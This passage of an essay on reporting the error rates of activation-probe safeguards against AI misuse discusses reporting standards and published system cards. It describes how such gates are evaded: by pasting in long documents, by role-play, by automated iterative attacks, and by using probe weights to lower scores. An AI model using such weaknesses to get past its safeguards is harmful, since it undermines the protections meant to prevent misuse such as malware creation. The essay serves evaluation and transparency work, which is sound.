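| Not tested | Other languages, images, files returned by tools, and requests spread over several messages. |
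| The claim ends | On any change to the model, chat format, probe, steering vector or policy; if a weekly check finds a false-positive rate above 2%; or on September 30, 2026. |

With 5,000 calibration prompts and a 1% limit, the conformal rule allows 49 scores above the threshold, so the operator used the 50th-highest score. The observed rate of 1.1% doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the rate for a single threshold can exceed 1%.

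The average detection rate over the contractor prompts and the three shifts is 60%, which describes none of the four well. A company whose employees routinely paste in long documents should plan for a detection rate of 23%.

### What existing standards require

STREAM is the most detailed of the existing standards discussed here. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and a report earns one point, half a point or none on each.

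Several criteria match items in the template. Developers must identify the model version they tested and list the active safeguards. They must also say whether they tried to bypass those safeguards and, for full credit, how hard they tried. Results need a measure of uncertainty. If developers compared test conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, they must report those results too.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers the threshold or error rates of a classifier that screens requests, because the standard is meant to show what a model can do. Developers have to disclose the presence of a gate, as with other safeguards, but not its performance. McCaslin and colleagues say STREAM would be fairly simple to extend to other capability domains such as cybersecurity, but covering gates would also require new criteria for error rates and shifts.

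STREAM also assesses only the reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as readers have enough information to recognise the flaws. Likewise, a poor gate could have a perfect report under the template above.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope in which the case holds. The scope corresponds to the template's entries on data sources, untested inputs and expiry. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes how developers split a broad claim into smaller, testable ones. For the imaginary gate, the broad claim might be that the assistant doesn't increase the risk of cyber-attacks beyond some limit, and one smaller claim might be that the gate catches at least 80% of malware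 requests in each tested format. The smaller claim would be false for role-play and long documents.

The format is deliberately flexible, so it doesn't specify which error rates a developer has to measure. But it makes a missing number easier to notice when the argument depends on that number.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is for developers of the most capable models. Its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. This principle supports repeating a gate's tests after deployment, but it doesn't specify a measure such as the miss rate at a fixed threshold. The code is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European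 Commission could enforce from August 2, 2026.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a template for developers' safety frameworks. An earlier version was based on a draft of the code. The template has headings for the effectiveness of safeguards, independent external assessors and updates to model reports, so developers would have an obvious place to report a gate's error rates and expiry conditions.

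### What developers published in 2026

By 2026, three large developers used activation-based classifiers as part of their safeguards. Google uses probes for Gemini, and Anthropic uses a probe to screen all of Claude Opus 5's traffic for harmful cyber requests. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

Anthropic clearly describes the design of its safeguards. The probe passes flagged traffic to a language model trained as a classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. The system card reports how many harmful cyber examples the complete safeguards flag and how often they block defensive work. These are useful measures of both kinds of error, but they don't give the probe's operating point, and the text describing the safeguards doesn't state the probe's layer or threshold. That text also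 reports only aggregate coverage of the harmful categories, so a reader can't identify the weakest one.

The source of the test data also matters. To measure how often the safeguards block searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. If the sample includes only requests that a monitoring probe flagged, it leaves out the requests that the probe missed. If the blocking system misses similar requests, the measured block rate will be too high.

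Anthropic tested resistance to attack on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. It discloses this and says its safeguards generally work equally well across snapshots. That may well be true of Anthropic's models, but Shire and Kim measured increases in false alarms after updates to small open models, which is a reason to publish the error rates for both snapshots.

Readers of the card could also easily attribute a result to the wrong system. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless but sensitive requests when it had no system prompt and 0.47% in Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic measured both rates without the real-time probes it uses in production, so they cover only the model's own refusals, and the deployed system could refuse more often.

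Google's public documents vary widely in detail. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives safety results as changes, such as −0.08% for unjustified refusals, which doesn't show whether the model refuses one borderline request in 1,000 or one in ten. The card also warns that its performance results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards.

The research paper by Kramár and colleagues comes much closer to the template because it gives a separate error rate for each kind of input. They also acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. However, the error rates are for research probes. Kramár and colleagues say their findings "directly informed" the probes Google deployed, but they don't report error rates for the deployed probes.

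### Registering predictions

A developer who sees the results first can choose which to emphasise. Suppose a gate catches 70% of harmful requests in each of ten new formats, and the developer tests it on 100 such requests per format. By chance alone, the best result will typically be about 77%. Reporting only that result would make the gate look better than it is, even though the number is genuine.

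Registration limits this freedom. Before testing, the developer records the threshold, the test sets, the measure and a predicted result for each shift, publicly or with a trusted outside organisation. The final report must then include every registered test. McCaslin and colleagues have a related criterion for capability tests, which requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they registered this in advance.

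Sadeghi and Becker's gating experiment shows the value of setting success criteria in advance. Their probe gate removed most of steering's harm on Llama, and they could easily have called that a success if they hadn't already decided how much of steering's benefit a gate must keep.

A wrong prediction is informative too. The imaginary operator expected to catch at least 70% of requests in long documents but caught 23%. The operator didn't understand how the probe would respond to long inputs, which is a reason to distrust the operator's expectations about untested inputs too.

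Registration doesn't make a test demanding, because a developer can register an easy test, or run it privately first and register a prediction that is certain to succeed. An outside reviewer can prevent both by choosing some of the test inputs and keeping them secret until the developer has finalized the gate. Plans can change for good reasons, such as when a test set turns out to have wrong labels. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to revise a registered interpretation, provided they disclose the change.

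### Does disclosure help attackers?

The main objection to such reports is that they show people how to get past the gate. If the operator of the imaginary assistant publishes the probe's 23% detection rate for long documents, anyone who wants malware will know to paste in a long document first. Publishing the probe's weights would help an attacker even more if the model is open, since the attacker could calculate which changes in wording lower the score.

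Secrecy offers only limited protection, because attackers can find weaknesses by trial and error. A user who is refused can try another wording. Anthropic's automated attacker works this way, with up to 400 calls to the model, feedback when the safeguards block it and the ability to return to an earlier point in the conversation. But searching takes time and skill, so it can still be worth keeping a weakness secret while the operator fixes it.

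McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The public report then includes a statement from that organisation. The European code also provides for private reporting. According to the law firm BCLP, its signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they place the model on the market.

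A gate's private annex could contain the probe's weights, the exact threshold, the prompts that got past the gate and the methods that produced them. Leaving out the threshold takes little from public readers, because they can't interpret a raw score of 2.41 without the weights. The error rates, untested inputs and expiry conditions should stay public, since customers need them to decide whether to rely on the gate.

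The hardest item to place is a severe weakness that the operator hasn't yet fixed. In the public report on the imaginary gate, the operator could state that it catches fewer than a third of harmful requests in one common format, and name the format only in the annex. Customers would then know that the gate has a serious weakness, but not whether it affects their own use.

Developers shouldn't decide alone what counts as sensitive, because they also have a commercial reason to hide poor results. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A reviewer's statement that the annex "appears satisfactory" would do little to prevent such concealment. The reviewer should state whether they reproduced the worst result, whether they chose any of the tests, and whether they found anything in the annex that contradicts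 the public figures.
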